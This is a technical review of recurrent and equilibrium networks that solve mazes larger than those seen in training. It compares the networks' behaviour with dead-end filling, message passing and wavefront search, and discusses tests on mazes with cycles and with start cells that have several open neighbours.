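# Limits of logical extrapolation in recurrent maze-solving networks

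## Recurrent networks that solve larger mazes than they were trained on

A recurrent maze-solving network is a neural network that takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the route through it. It repeatedly applies the same block of layers to an internal array of numbers, called its hidden state. In most neural networks, the designer fixes the number of layers before training, which also limits how much computation each input can get. Whoever runs a recurrent network can instead repeat the block any number of times, whether thirty or ten thousand, without changing the weights.

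In 2021 and 2022, a group based mostly at the University of Maryland trained recurrent networks on very small mazes and found that the networks could solve far larger ones if they ran for longer. Researchers call this logical extrapolation, which means solving harder problems than those in training, usually by running more iterations at test time. An iteration is one application of the network's repeated block. Mazes are convenient for studying logical extrapolation because researchers can make the problem harder by enlarging the maze, and can compare the networks with exact maze-solving algorithms.

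### The task and its standard mazes

The input is a colour image in which walls are black, open squares are white, the start is green and the goal is red. The output is a black-and-white image of the same size, white along the route and black everywhere else. For each pixel the network computes two scores, one for "on the route" and one for "off the route", and the higher score decides the colour. Each training example pairs a maze with its solution, without any intermediate steps.

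*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task, using mazes generated by randomised depth-first search. The generator starts with a square grid of cells and a wall between every pair of neighbours. From an arbitrary cell, it removes the wall to a random unvisited neighbour and moves there, then repeats this from the new cell. When it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbour, it backs up to the last cell that still has one. It stops when it has visited every cell.

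Each wall the maze-generation algorithm removes connects exactly one new cell to the rest, so the algorithm never creates a second route to a cell it has already reached. The resulting passages form a spanning tree, a network that reaches every cell and contains no loops. A maze like this is called acyclic, and exactly one route joins any two of its cells.

The usual size label needs a little unpacking. "9×9" counts the squares in the drawn maze, and only some of those squares are cells. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, who released the mazes as a public package, draw one square for each cell and one for each possible passage between neighbouring cells. A grid with g cells on a side therefore gives a maze of n = 2g − 1 squares on a side, and a 9×9 maze is really a 5×5 lattice of cells. That lattice has 25 cells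 and 40 places where a passage could be, of which the generator opens 24. In the image each square takes up 2×2 pixels, and a black border three pixels wide runs round the outside, so a 9×9 maze becomes a picture of 24×24 pixels. (This dataset paper swaps the colours of start and goal, which is harmless, since the route is the same in both directions.)

A 5×5 lattice has only 25 cells. By comparison, a 13×13 maze has 49, a 59×59 maze has 900 and a 201×201 maze has 10,201.

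The dataset paper describes the start and goal as two random cells, but *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the start in these mazes is always a dead end, a cell with exactly one open neighbour. If so, the training mazes have two regularities, no loops and a dead-end start, and larger mazes have them too. A test that changes only the size therefore cannot show whether a network depends on either of them.

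Studies also differ in what they count as a correct answer. When Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced the task, they compared the output with the stored solution pixel by pixel and counted the maze as a failure if even one pixel was wrong. Knutson and colleagues count an output as correct if it is a valid route of minimal length. The two rules should give the same result on acyclic mazes, which have only one route. The results can differ when a maze has loops and two routes tie for shortest, because the stored solution contains only one of them.

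### One block, applied many times

Write $d$ for the maze image and $u_j$ for the hidden state after $j$ iterations. The repeated block is a function $T$, and a small readout network $P$ turns a hidden state into a black-and-white image. In the notation of Knutson and colleagues, the network computes

$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d), \quad j = 1, \dots, K,$$

and its answer is $P(u_K)$. The same $T$, with the same weights, appears at every step. This is weight sharing, and it is what makes $K$ a free choice at test time. A feed-forward network has separate weights in each layer, so to run it for longer one would have to invent new layers and train them. The recurrent network that Knutson and colleagues test has about 0.78 million weights, whether it runs for 30 iterations or 3,000.

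All the layers are convolutions with 3×3 filters, so each layer computes a pixel's new value from only the old values of that pixel and its eight neighbours. The same rule applies at every pixel, so a network trained on 24×24 images accepts images of any size without modification. Information can travel only one pixel per layer, so it moves between distant parts of the maze step by step through the pixels in between.

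A second design drops the count of iterations altogether. An equilibrium model reads its answer from a hidden state that the block leaves unchanged:

$$u^* = T(u^*, d), \quad \text{answer } P(u^*).$$

Such a state is a fixed point of $T$. One can think of the model as a recurrent network of infinite depth, although in practice a numerical solver searches for the fixed point directly. The condition $u^* = T(u^*, d)$ has the same form for small and large mazes, which makes the model attractive for extrapolation. In 2022, Anil and colleagues built an equilibrium maze solver and trained it to reach the same long-run behaviour from any initial state, a property they call path independence. Knutson and colleagues call this solver PI-Net.

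### The first results, from 9×9 to 13×13

In the earliest maze experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained and tested networks on mazes of the same size, so they did not test extrapolation. They compared recurrent networks with feed-forward networks of the same depth, counting a repeated layer each time it runs. The two kinds performed almost identically. Both improved with depth and kept improving past 20 layers, although by the paper's count 12 layers are enough for a pixel's output to depend on the whole of a 13×13 maze. The networks evidently needed more layers to process the maze than to bring all of it into range.

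The difference between recurrent and feed-forward networks appeared when the test mazes were larger than the training mazes. In 2021 Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 10,000 of size 13×13. With 44 layers in total, recurrent networks solved about 30% of the larger mazes and feed-forward networks about 23%. The gap was modest, but the recurrent networks, unlike the feed-forward ones, could also apply the same block more times in testing than in training. Without retraining, a recurrent network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes when it ran for 20 iterations, and upward of 70% when it ran for 25.

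In the dissertation *Deep Thinking Systems*, Schwarzschild (2023) reports that recurrent and feed-forward networks both exceed 97% accuracy on unseen 13×13 mazes when trained on mazes of that size. Feed-forward networks can therefore represent a good solver for 13×13 mazes, but training on 9×9 mazes does not produce one.

### Recall and the progressive loss

The increase from 25 cells to 49 is still small, and running these first networks for much longer made them worse, a failure known as overthinking. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) changed both the architecture and the training to extrapolate to larger mazes.

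The architectural change is recall, which other papers call input injection. The 2021 networks received the maze only at the start, and each later iteration used only the hidden state, $u_j = T(u_{j-1})$. If a detail of the maze got distorted, the network could not restore it. With recall, each iteration receives the original maze image stacked on top of the current hidden state, and one extra convolution merges the two before the rest of the block runs. This is why $d$ appears inside $T$ in the equations above.

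The change to training is a second loss term, the progressive loss. Ordinary training runs the block a fixed number of times $m$ (30 for the mazes) and penalises wrong pixels at the end. A network could satisfy this by learning a routine that works only on a 30-step schedule, with some operations that matter at iteration 5 and others at iteration 29. Such a routine would be useless at iteration 900. To discourage it, Bansal and colleagues add the following to every training step:

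1. Draw a random number $n$ between 0 and $m - 1$, and run the block $n$ times on the maze without tracking gradients. The result is a partial solution, and the training step treats it as a given.
2. Draw a random number $k$ between 1 and $m - n$, and run the block $k$ more times from that partial solution, now tracking gradients.
3. Compare the output with the correct route. The resulting error, $L_{\text{prog}}$, adjusts the weights only through the last $k$ iterations.
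4. Run the ordinary $m$ iterations from scratch to get the usual error $L_{\text{full}}$, and minimise the mixture $(1 - \alpha) L_{\text{full}} + \alpha L_{\text{prog}}$.

Suppose $n$ is 12 and $k$ is 7. The network then has seven iterations to improve the state it reached after the first twelve, and training does not adjust the weights based on how it reached that state. Since $n$ and $k$ keep changing, the block does best if it makes progress from whatever state it is given.

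The random starting point seems to matter. Bansal and colleagues tried fixing $n$ at zero on a simpler task, in which the network computes the running parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). They trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. With $n$ fixed, average accuracy on the longer strings fell from about 97% to 90%. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies the same test to transformers with a repeated block. For mazes, the best value of $\alpha$ that Bansal and colleagues tried was only 0.01, so the ordinary loss still carries 99% of the weight.

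### From 59×59 to 801×801

Networks with both changes are much more accurate. The table gives the average peak accuracy that Bansal and colleagues report for networks trained on 9×9 mazes, where a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is correct.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 86% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 86% | 0% |
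| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 83% |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 97% |

Only networks with recall succeed on 59×59 mazes. Adding the progressive loss raises their average accuracy and reduces the reported spread between training runs from about 15 percentage points to less than one. These figures describe only successful training, because the averages exclude runs that did not reach 99% accuracy on the training mazes. That threshold removed one in five of the networks with recall.

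The feed-forward networks may have scored zero in the table simply because they have too few layers. Their 124 layers are just about enough to carry a signal straight across the image of a 59×59 maze, which is 124 pixels wide. Each square is two pixels wide, so a signal can travel at most 62 squares along a route, and routes in a maze of 900 cells can be much longer. But the recurrent networks without recall also scored zero, even with up to about a thousand iterations, so enough depth is necessary for long routes but clearly not sufficient.

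Some sensible-looking losses don't produce networks that extrapolate to much larger mazes. At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues tried a loss that penalises long run times by putting more weight on errors at later iterations. Networks trained with it scored above 99% on the training mazes and solved about 94% of 33×33 mazes, but they solved none of the 59×59 mazes. A network can therefore do well on mazes several times the training size and still fail on mazes about twice that size.

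The best networks can solve even larger mazes. Bansal and colleagues report 74% accuracy on a set of 100 mazes of size 201×201. The 26 failures were nearly correct. Each image has 166,464 pixels, but 20 of the failures have exactly one wrong pixel and none has more than seven. These mazes have about 400 times as many cells as the training mazes, and the example printed in the paper took 2,000 iterations. The paper also shows a single solved maze of size 801×801, with 160,801 cells. The text gives 20,000 iterations for this maze, while the figure caption gives 10,000. The stated depth of 100,004 layers matches the larger number, at five layers per iteration plus four at the ends. One example can't establish a success rate, but it shows that the process can keep working toward a correct solution for hundreds of times longer than in training.

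Knutson and colleagues focus their tests on two networks, one of which is the best recurrent maze solver from this work, which has recall and was trained with progressive loss. They call it DT-Net, after the Maryland group's name for its networks, "deep thinking".

### What success on size leaves open

Bansal and colleagues say their network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm". Knutson and colleagues define learning an algorithm as learning a correct and interpretable procedure that scales to harder problems, and the size results are strong evidence for the scaling part of that definition. A network that had memorised 9×9 mazes, or patterns specific to them, would be unlikely to solve a maze of 10,201 cells to within a few pixels. The block must have learned some rule that still works when it is applied thousands of times to a much larger image.

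Correctness is harder to establish, because none of the mazes in these tests has loops. A procedure that works only on such mazes would get a perfect score at every size. If Knutson and colleagues are right that every maze in the dataset starts at a dead end, a procedure that works only from dead ends would also get a perfect score.

Even if the network did learn an algorithm, size tests don't show which one either. Schwarzschild and colleagues computed the original solutions with Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches outward from the start and keeps track of distances. But when only one route exists, every correct method returns the same picture, so the training labels contain no information about the method that produced them. The network might search, meaning that it considers alternative routes and selects among them by a criterion such as length. Or it might use local propagation, in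 which each cell changes only in response to nearby cells and the route emerges without any comparison of candidates. For example, it might repeatedly close off dead ends until only the route is left.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues printed the output of a small recurrent network after each iteration. At the fourth iteration, two routes led away from the red square. One of them faded over the next three iterations, and at the seventh the output matched the solution. The researchers saw a similarity to known search algorithms, and narrowing two routes to one does look like search. The same outputs would also be expected if the network were closing a dead-end branch from its far end and had not finished by the fourth iteration.

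## What known maze-solving procedures do when a maze has cycles

A procedure that compares routes and one that closes dead ends produce the same output on an acyclic maze, but their outputs differ when opening another wall creates a cycle. Working out these differences on paper before running any network turns the vague question of whether it is searching into predictions about pixels, iteration counts and recovery from errors.

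### Dead-end filling

A maze can be treated as a set of cells joined by open passages, with a start s and a goal t. In each round, dead-end filling closes every cell except s and t that has at most one open neighbour. It stops when a round closes nothing, and the cells still open are its answer.

Here is a maze with six cells:

```
s — a — b — t
    |   |
    c   d
```

The first round closes c and d, which have one neighbour each. Now a and b have two open neighbours each, so the second round closes nothing. The remaining cells, s, a, b and t, form the route.

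This works on every acyclic maze, and the proof has two halves.

*Filling never closes a cell on the route.* Each route cell between s and t has two neighbours that are also on the route. The whole route is open before the first round, so each of these cells has two open neighbours and the rule does not apply to it. The route therefore stays open after that round, and the same argument applies to every later round.

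*Filling closes every cell off the route.* Suppose it stops while some off-route cells are still open, and consider one of those the most steps from the route. Because the maze has no loops, only one of its passages leads towards the route, and any other open neighbour would be even farther away. No open cell is farther away, so this cell has at most one open neighbour and filling would not have stopped.

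The proof does not depend on how many neighbours s has. If three corridors leave the start and one leads to the goal, the other two close from their tips inward, like any other side branch.

The number of filling rounds depends on the depth of the deepest side branch, not the length of the route. A thousand-cell corridor whose only side branches are one cell long takes one round. If s and t are neighbours but a 50-cell dead-end corridor starts at s, filling takes 50 rounds.

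### Adding a loop

Opening a passage between c and d in the six-cell maze gives c the neighbours a and d, and d the neighbours b and c, so no cell qualifies for closing. The short route s–a–b–t and the detour s–a–c–d–b–t both stay open, and the output is a ring with a tail at each end rather than a route.

Filling never breaks a loop, wherever the loop lies in the maze. Every cell on a loop has two neighbours on that loop, so the first-round argument applies to the loop just as it does to the route.

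It is tempting to conclude that filling leaves all the possible routes and nothing else. That is wrong, as a loop at the end of a side corridor shows:

```
s — a — b — t
    |
    e
    |
    f — g
    |   |
    h — i
```

Anyone who goes down through e has to come back through e, so no route without repeated cells uses this part of the maze. But dead-end filling leaves the whole appendage in place, because e, g, h and i each have two open neighbours (a and f in the case of e) and f has three. A hanging loop is therefore a useful diagnostic, since a procedure that collected candidate routes would leave it out. Knutson and colleagues noticed loops surviving in the outputs of DT-Net, which led them to compare it in detail with dead-end filling (they found a 98.8% match).

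Filling's failure rate on mazes with loops also follows from a short calculation. Knutson and colleagues create loops by opening each remaining wall of an acyclic maze with probability $p$, which they call percolation. A lattice with $g$ cells on a side has $2g(g-1)$ places for a passage, and the acyclic maze uses $g^2-1$ of them, which leaves $(g-1)^2$ walls. Opening any one of these walls creates a loop, and any loop spoils the output. Filling is therefore right exactly when all the walls stay shut:

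$$\Pr(\text{filling is correct}) = (1-p)^{(g-1)^2}.$$

For 9×9 mazes, which have 16 such walls, this gives 85% at $p = 0.01$ and 19% at $p = 0.1$. For 59×59 mazes, with 841 walls, it gives 43% at $p = 0.001$ and about one maze in 5,000 at $p = 0.01$. Extra iterations would not help, because filling has already stopped.

### A wavefront of distances

The standard way to find a shortest route is to spread distances outward from the start. Set $d_s = 0$, give every other cell a very large number, and keep applying

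$$d_v = 1 + \min_{u \text{ next to } v} d_u \qquad (v \neq s).$$

After $k$ updates, every cell within $k$ steps of the start has its correct distance. Once the goal has a distance, the procedure traces a path back from it, moving each time to a neighbour whose distance is smaller by one, until it reaches the start. This is breadth-first search, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used it to generate the solutions in their public dataset. When all steps have the same length, it gives the same distances as Dijkstra's algorithm.

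In the six-cell maze with c and d connected, the distances from s are 1 for a, 2 for b and c, and 3 for d and t. The trace from t goes to b, then a, then s. Cell d is also next to b, but it is farther from s than b is, so the trace never enters the detour. For the same reason, it never enters a hanging loop.

When the start and the goal are at opposite corners of a four-cell square, the two routes between them tie at two steps each, and the goal has two neighbours at distance 1 from the start. A rule with a fixed preference, such as "up before left", chooses one of them. Convolutional filters can express such a preference because they have separate weights for each direction. Without a preference, the trace marks both sides and produces a closed ring, as filling does. The two procedures are therefore easier to tell apart in mazes where one side of the loop is clearly longer.

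The time a wavefront method takes grows with the length of the route and not with the depth of side branches, the reverse of dead-end filling. The wave needs as many updates as the route has steps, and tracing the route back takes the same number again. Two waves, one from each end, can meet in the middle and trace back outward, which halves the total.

A 9×9 maze has 25 cells, so no distance in the training data can exceed 24, while distances in a 201×201 maze could in principle reach 10,200. A network that stored distance as the size of some feature would have to handle values hundreds of times larger than any in training. To avoid this, each cell can record only the direction from which the wave first arrived, which is enough for the trace. But each cell then writes its record once and keeps it, which is a drawback when something goes wrong.

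### Recovering from a wrong state

Plain filling cannot repair cells of the hidden state that are wrong partway through a run, because it can only close cells. If an error closes cell a in the six-cell maze, a stays closed and the route stays blocked.

The procedure cannot recover from a mistaken closure just by using recall to reopen any closed cell that is passable in the original maze and has two open neighbours. Suppose that in the acyclic version of the maze, with c and d already closed, a is closed by mistake. In the next update a reopens because it has two open neighbours, s and b, but b closes because its only open neighbour was t. One update later b reopens and a closes. The two cells alternate forever and the route never comes back, because one bit per cell does not record which side the error came from.

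Recording direction solves the problem. For each pair of neighbouring cells u and v, let $m_{u \to v}$ be a message of 0 or 1 that passes from u to v, with a separate message for the opposite direction. At every update:

- $m_{u \to v}$ becomes 1 if u is s or t, or if some neighbour of u other than v is currently sending 1 to u. Otherwise it becomes 0.
- The output keeps a cell if the cell is s or t, or if it receives 1 from at least two neighbours.

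A message of 1 is meant to indicate that an endpoint (the start or the goal) lies somewhere behind it. On an acyclic maze, the messages become correct from any initial state. The message leaving a dead end depends on no other message, so it is correct after one update. Messages that depend only on that one are correct after two updates, and so on inward. The same holds for chains that begin at an endpoint. Every chain is finite because there are no loops, so the updates eventually remove all the initial errors. A route cell then receives 1 from both directions along the route, while an off-route cell receives 1 only from the side that leads to the route, so the output is the same as the filling result.

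If the maze is connected, a false value can't keep circulating around a loop. The argument takes three steps, and it is harder than for a maze without loops because a message can depend on itself through a loop.

1. *Compare two extreme runs.* Changing some current messages from 0 to 1 can never make a later message go from 1 to 0. A run from any initial state therefore stays between the run that starts with all messages at 0 and the run that starts with all at 1. If those two runs end in the same place, every run ends there.

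2. *Find what survives from all 1s.* Call a cell "behind" $m_{u \to v}$ if one can reach it from u without using the passage between u and v. If the cells behind the message include no endpoint and no loop, they form an ordinary blind branch, and zeros from its dead ends eventually turn the message to 0. So a message that stays at 1 has an endpoint or a loop behind it.

3. *Show that the run from all 0s gets there too.* In that run, a message becomes 1, and stays 1, once a walk from an endpoint can arrive through it without ever turning round on the spot. If an endpoint lies behind the message, such a walk obviously exists. If only a loop lies behind it, then both endpoints are on v's side. The walk can come from an endpoint to v, enter through u, go once round the loop and leave through u to v, again without turning on the spot. Both extreme runs therefore end with the same messages.

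These messages give the same result as filling. Suppose the output keeps a cell v, other than s and t, because it receives 1 from $u_1$ and $u_2$. Then v sends 1 to $u_1$ because it receives 1 from $u_2$. Since $u_1$ is either an endpoint or also receives 1 from another neighbour, the output keeps $u_1$, and it keeps $u_2$ for the same reason. Every kept cell other than s and t therefore has two kept neighbours, so by the first-round argument filling never closes a kept cell. Conversely, suppose filling leaves v open. Then v has two open neighbours, and a walk that leaves v through either one and stays on open cells never gets stuck. It reaches an endpoint or goes on forever, which in a finite maze requires a loop. Both neighbours therefore send 1 to v, and the output keeps v.

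Message passing reaches the same result as dead-end filling from any initial state, with or without loops, in at most as many updates as there are directed passages. It also makes the same mistakes as filling, including keeping hanging loops, because a message that enters one comes back out. Using separate messages for the start and the goal would not change that, since both would enter the loop and come back out.

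This derivation shows that a procedure can behave like dead-end filling and still recover from a scrambled state, whether or not anyone has found that procedure inside a network. Networks with recall do recover when Bansal and colleagues replace the hidden state with one from another maze, which rules out plain filling but does not rule out the message version. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues also have enough storage for the messages, since a cell has at most four incoming messages and the hidden state has 128 numbers for every pixel.

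A wavefront can also recover, so recovery doesn't count in favour of search. Suppose each cell keeps recomputing $d_v$ from its neighbours, starting from arbitrary non-negative numbers. After $k$ updates, every cell's number is at least the smaller of $k$ and its true distance, and no cell within $k$ steps of the start has a number above its true distance. After as many updates as the largest true distance, every number is correct. If each cell also keeps recomputing the trace back, the trace then corrects itself from the goal towards the start. The version in which each cell records a direction once and keeps it cannot correct errors this way. Recovery therefore distinguishes procedures that keep rewriting their state from procedures that write it once.

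### The speed limit of convolution

All of these procedures update a cell from its immediate neighbours, and the networks are also largely limited to local updates. In the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues, each layer moves information at most one pixel and each iteration has five layers, so information moves at most five pixels per iteration.

Neighbouring cells lie four pixels apart in the images, with a passage square between them. A signal that follows a corridor cell by cell can cover at most five pixels, or 1.25 cells, per iteration. In the earlier networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, an iteration had four layers, so the limit was exactly one cell. Walls do not block the filters, so a pixel can be affected by what is across a wall sooner than a signal could reach it along the corridor. A network might use this to take some shortcuts, to which the step-by-step limit does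 not apply.

There is some direct evidence that reach matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks with dilated filters, which sample pixels that are spaced apart, so that each layer reaches farther without extra weights. When networks trained on 9×9 mazes were tested on 13×13 mazes, dilation raised the accuracy of recurrent networks from about 13% to 34% with 20 layers, and from about 23% to 50% with 36 layers. Feed-forward networks with 36 layers improved less, from about 18% to 27%. Because dilation helped the recurrent networks more, reach can't be the whole explanation for their advantage.

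The speed limit makes wall following, a classic method, implausible. A wall follower walks with one hand on the wall, which amounts to moving a single marker through the maze. In an acyclic maze of 900 cells (59×59), a full circuit takes 1,798 moves, since the marker crosses each of the 899 passages twice. The accuracy of the networks of Bansal and colleagues peaked at 984 iterations on average, which is enough for at most 1,230 moves. The marker would not have reached many of the goals by then, yet the networks solved 97% of the mazes, so they must be working on many parts of the maze at once.

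The training limit of 30 iterations only weakly distinguishes dead-end filling from wavefront methods. Thirty iterations are enough for 37 moves along a corridor, while the longest possible route in a 9×9 maze has 24 moves and the deepest possible side branch has 23 cells. Filling therefore fits within the limit, as does a pair of waves starting from the two ends. A single wave that has to travel out and back would need 48 updates in the worst case and would exceed the limit on any route longer than 18 moves. This counts somewhat against a single wave, but only on the longest training routes.

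### Search carried out by local propagation

Breadth-first search can run in a network that uses only information from neighbouring cells at each step, because its wavefront spreads locally. Dividing the possibilities into "search or local propagation" is therefore misleading. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) gives hand-coded examples, one for finding shortest paths and another for extracting the path afterwards. A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell applies the same small neural network to its own state and its neighbours' states, much as a repeated convolutional block does.

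The arithmetic is simple in both cases. The networks' nonlinearity is $\max(0, x)$, and a minimum takes only one of these, because $\min(x, y) = x - \max(0, x - y)$. For filling, let $o_v$ be 1 if cell v is open and 0 if not, let $n_v$ be its number of open neighbours, and let $e_v$ be 1 for the start and the goal and 0 elsewhere. One round is then

$$o_v \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}(4o_v + n_v + 4e_v - 5),$$

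where clip replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. An open cell with one open neighbour gets 0, an open cell with two gets 1, and a closed cell gets 0 whatever its neighbours do. That is a weighted sum followed by a cut-off, about the simplest thing a convolutional network can compute.

The architecture permits both dead-end filling and wavefront propagation, but restricts the network to local operations. It leaves open what information the network propagates and whether the network compares alternative routes. Filling propagates a yes or no about what lies behind a passage. Both routes round a loop get a yes, and no operation compares them. A wavefront propagates a length, and taking the minimum compares the two routes. If a network has learned a procedure that can fairly be called search, then making one side of a loop longer should switch the output to the other side, even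 when the change is far from the fork.

Training on acyclic mazes does little to encourage such a comparison. Each cell has only one route to it, so the minimum never compares two routes, and a wave that copied the first value to arrive would have the same training error. A network trained this way could learn a wavefront without learning a working rule for loops. Failure on mazes with loops is therefore much weaker evidence for filling than the way the output fails, with whole loops and their corridors left in place.

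### What each procedure predicts

On an acyclic maze, filling, message passing and a wavefront are all correct, however many neighbours the start cell has. Knutson and colleagues report that trained networks fail on some of these mazes, and none of the three procedures in its pure form explains those failures.

If the start is always a dead end in training, its only open neighbour is always on the route (or is the goal itself). A network could therefore learn a shortcut: colour whatever is next to the start without checking where it leads. This would never be wrong in training, but with three open neighbours it would colour two cells too many. The errors would cluster around the start and become more common as its number of neighbours grows, while the size of the maze would make little difference.

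In the table, "wavefront" means the version that keeps recomputing its distances and its trace.

| Test | Plain filling | Filling by messages | Wavefront with trace back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop between start and goal, sides of unequal length | Both sides stay | Both sides stay | Only the shorter side stays |
| Loop at the end of a side corridor | Loop and corridor stay | Loop and corridor stay | Neither appears |
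| Start with several neighbours, no loops | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Iterations needed on an acyclic maze grow with | Depth of the deepest side branch | Route length if messages begin at 0, deepest side branch if they begin at 1 | Route length |
| State wrong partway through | Wrongly closed cells stay closed | Returns to the filling result | Returns to a shortest route |

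## Tests on larger mazes, different start cells and mazes with cycles

Knutson and colleagues tested two networks that other groups had trained and released, DT-Net and PI-Net, on mazes unlike those used in training. They made the mazes larger, let the start cell have several open neighbours, and opened extra walls to create cycles. Both networks have about 0.78 million weights and learned from the same 50,000 mazes of size 9×9, so neither the number of weights nor the training mazes can explain why they perform differently.

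### Larger mazes

For the size test, Knutson and colleagues generated 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99, without cycles and with the start at a dead end. The largest have 2,500 cells, a hundred times as many as the training mazes. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze at every size. PI-Net solved every 9×9 maze and nearly all mazes of the other sizes up to 59×59, but its accuracy fell on larger ones. It scored the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000 at every size, so more iterations would not have helped, although a memory setting in its numerical solver does affect its accuracy. For both networks, extra iterations usually raised accuracy and never lowered it.

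Knutson and colleagues used a small sample of 100 mazes per size because the 99×99 mazes took hours to run. A network that fails on 3% of mazes would still solve 100 out of 100 about one time in twenty, so the perfect score at 59×59 is compatible with the 97% average that Bansal and colleagues reported for networks of this design. The score is also weak evidence of how well the network would do on much larger mazes, since Bansal and colleagues measured only 74% at 201×201.

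A newer type of network has closed that gap. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton on the same kind of 9×9 mazes. It has only about 10,000 weights, and training took three minutes. The table compares its accuracy with that of Bansal and colleagues' network.

| Maze size | Bansal and colleagues | Iterations | Cellular automaton | Iterations |
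|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 | 99.9% | 100 | 100.0% | 300 |
| 59×59 | 97.3% | 1,000 | 100.0% | 2,000 |
| 201×201 | 74.0% | 2,000 | 100.0% | 13,000 |

The automaton's score at 201×201 comes from 1,000 mazes, ten times as many as Bansal and colleagues used. The automaton needs more iterations, but each requires so little computation that its total arithmetic per maze is about 44 times less.

The automaton does have an easier input than DT-Net, which receives a colour image and has to learn what a wall is. The automaton receives one symbol per square, and a wall symbol fills the square's entire state and never changes, so no signal can pass through walls. Etcheverry and colleagues also rotated and reflected the training mazes, and often resumed training from states that the automaton had reached earlier, much as the progressive loss does. They added noise to these states and erased patches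 of them. In their ablation tests, resuming from earlier states and disturbing them were both critical for solving larger mazes.

Etcheverry and colleagues describe the learned procedure as a wavefront that explores many corridors in parallel, followed by waves that travel back and prune the dead ends. They call it a "seemingly exact" pathfinding algorithm. But the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes and are all acyclic, so even a perfect score at 201×201 does not show that the automaton can choose between two routes.

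### Start cells with several neighbours

A correct solver of acyclic mazes should work from any start cell. Knutson and colleagues tested this by picking the start at random from all cells except the goal and those next to it. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. With 100 mazes per test, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 63% to 80% for DT-Net and 88% to 97% for PI-Net, so the gap between the two networks is unlikely to be due to chance.

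These averages understate the problem, because a randomly chosen start is sometimes a dead end anyway. In fact every acyclic maze has dead ends. A maze with $c$ cells has $c-1$ passages, and counting the ends of those passages gives

$$n_1 = 2 + n_3 + 2n_4,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cells with $k$ open neighbours. Suppose that a fifth of the random starts were dead ends and that DT-Net solved all of those mazes. An overall accuracy of 72% would then mean 65% on the rest. Knutson and colleagues also report that accuracy falls steadily as the start cell's number of open neighbours rises.

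The failure rate stayed roughly level as the mazes grew to 99×99. If an error were equally likely at every cell, a 28% failure rate on 25 cells would become near-certain failure on 2,500 cells, because $0.72^{100}$ is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. The errors must therefore come from something that each maze contains only once, and the start cell is the obvious candidate.

The failed outputs partly fit this explanation. In the examples that Knutson and colleagues print, the mistakes are often in the start cell or right beside it, as they would be if the network coloured whatever adjoins the start. But a network that always used this shortcut would fail whenever the start had several neighbours, and both networks solve some of these mazes. Some failed outputs also lack large parts of the correct route, whereas the shortcut only adds cells. One guess is that a wrong value beside the start sometimes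 spreads along the route. Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they failed.

DT-Net was better on large mazes and PI-Net was better on new start cells, so a network's score on larger mazes poorly predicts its score on other changes. The training mazes alone also do not determine how a network responds to a new kind of start. With only one trained copy of each network, it is hard to say whether the difference comes from their designs or from chance in training.

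### Did the training mazes always start at a dead end?

The start-cell test differs from training only if the training mazes always started at a dead end, as Knutson and colleagues say, and the published descriptions disagree about this. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that generated the test mazes and presents its dead-end option as a way to replicate the exact distribution of the original dataset. This supports Knutson's account but is not independent confirmation, because Knutson co-wrote the paper and the two papers share several other authors.

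Schwarzschild and colleagues originally described the two end points as random and did not mention dead ends. Schwarzschild's dissertation repeats this description, also without mentioning dead ends. The dissertation is inconsistent about colours too, since the start is red in the main text but green in the captions of its two largest mazes. The colours could matter because, if only one end point is always a dead end, the network can learn a rule that applies to only one colour.

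The test results support Knutson and colleagues. Networks of DT-Net's design solved 99.9% of the original 13×13 mazes. If those mazes had random starts, DT-Net should have failed on about a quarter of them, as it did on Knutson and colleagues' random-start mazes. Some other difference between the new and original images is unlikely to explain those failures, because DT-Net solved every new maze with a dead-end start. The original generator most likely placed starts only at dead ends, a rule that its written descriptions leave out. Anyone with the dataset could check this by counting the open neighbours of the green square in each training image.

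The dead-end rule that Knutson and colleagues describe applies only to the start. If the goals in their size test often had several neighbours, DT-Net handles such goals well and has trouble only when the start has several neighbours. This would be expected if the training mazes had dead-end starts and unrestricted goals.

### How percolation adds cycles

For the third test, Knutson and colleagues raised the percolation probability $p$. The generator, in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* module, takes an acyclic maze and opens each remaining wall with probability $p$, so at $p = 1$ there are no walls between cells.

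Each opened wall adds one independent cycle. The number of independent cycles is the number of passages minus the number of cells, plus one. The number of distinct loops can be higher, because two loops that share a passage also form a third loop around the outside of both.

A maze with $g$ cells on a side therefore gains $p(g-1)^2$ cycles on average. The table shows how quickly this grows.

| Maze size | Walls that can open | Average cycles, p = 0.01 | Still acyclic, p = 0.01 | Average cycles, p = 0.1 | Still acyclic, p = 0.1 |
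|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 16 | 0.16 | 85% | 1.6 | 18.5% |
| 19×19 | 81 | 0.81 | 44% | 8.1 | 0.02% |
| 49×49 | 576 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 58 | almost none |
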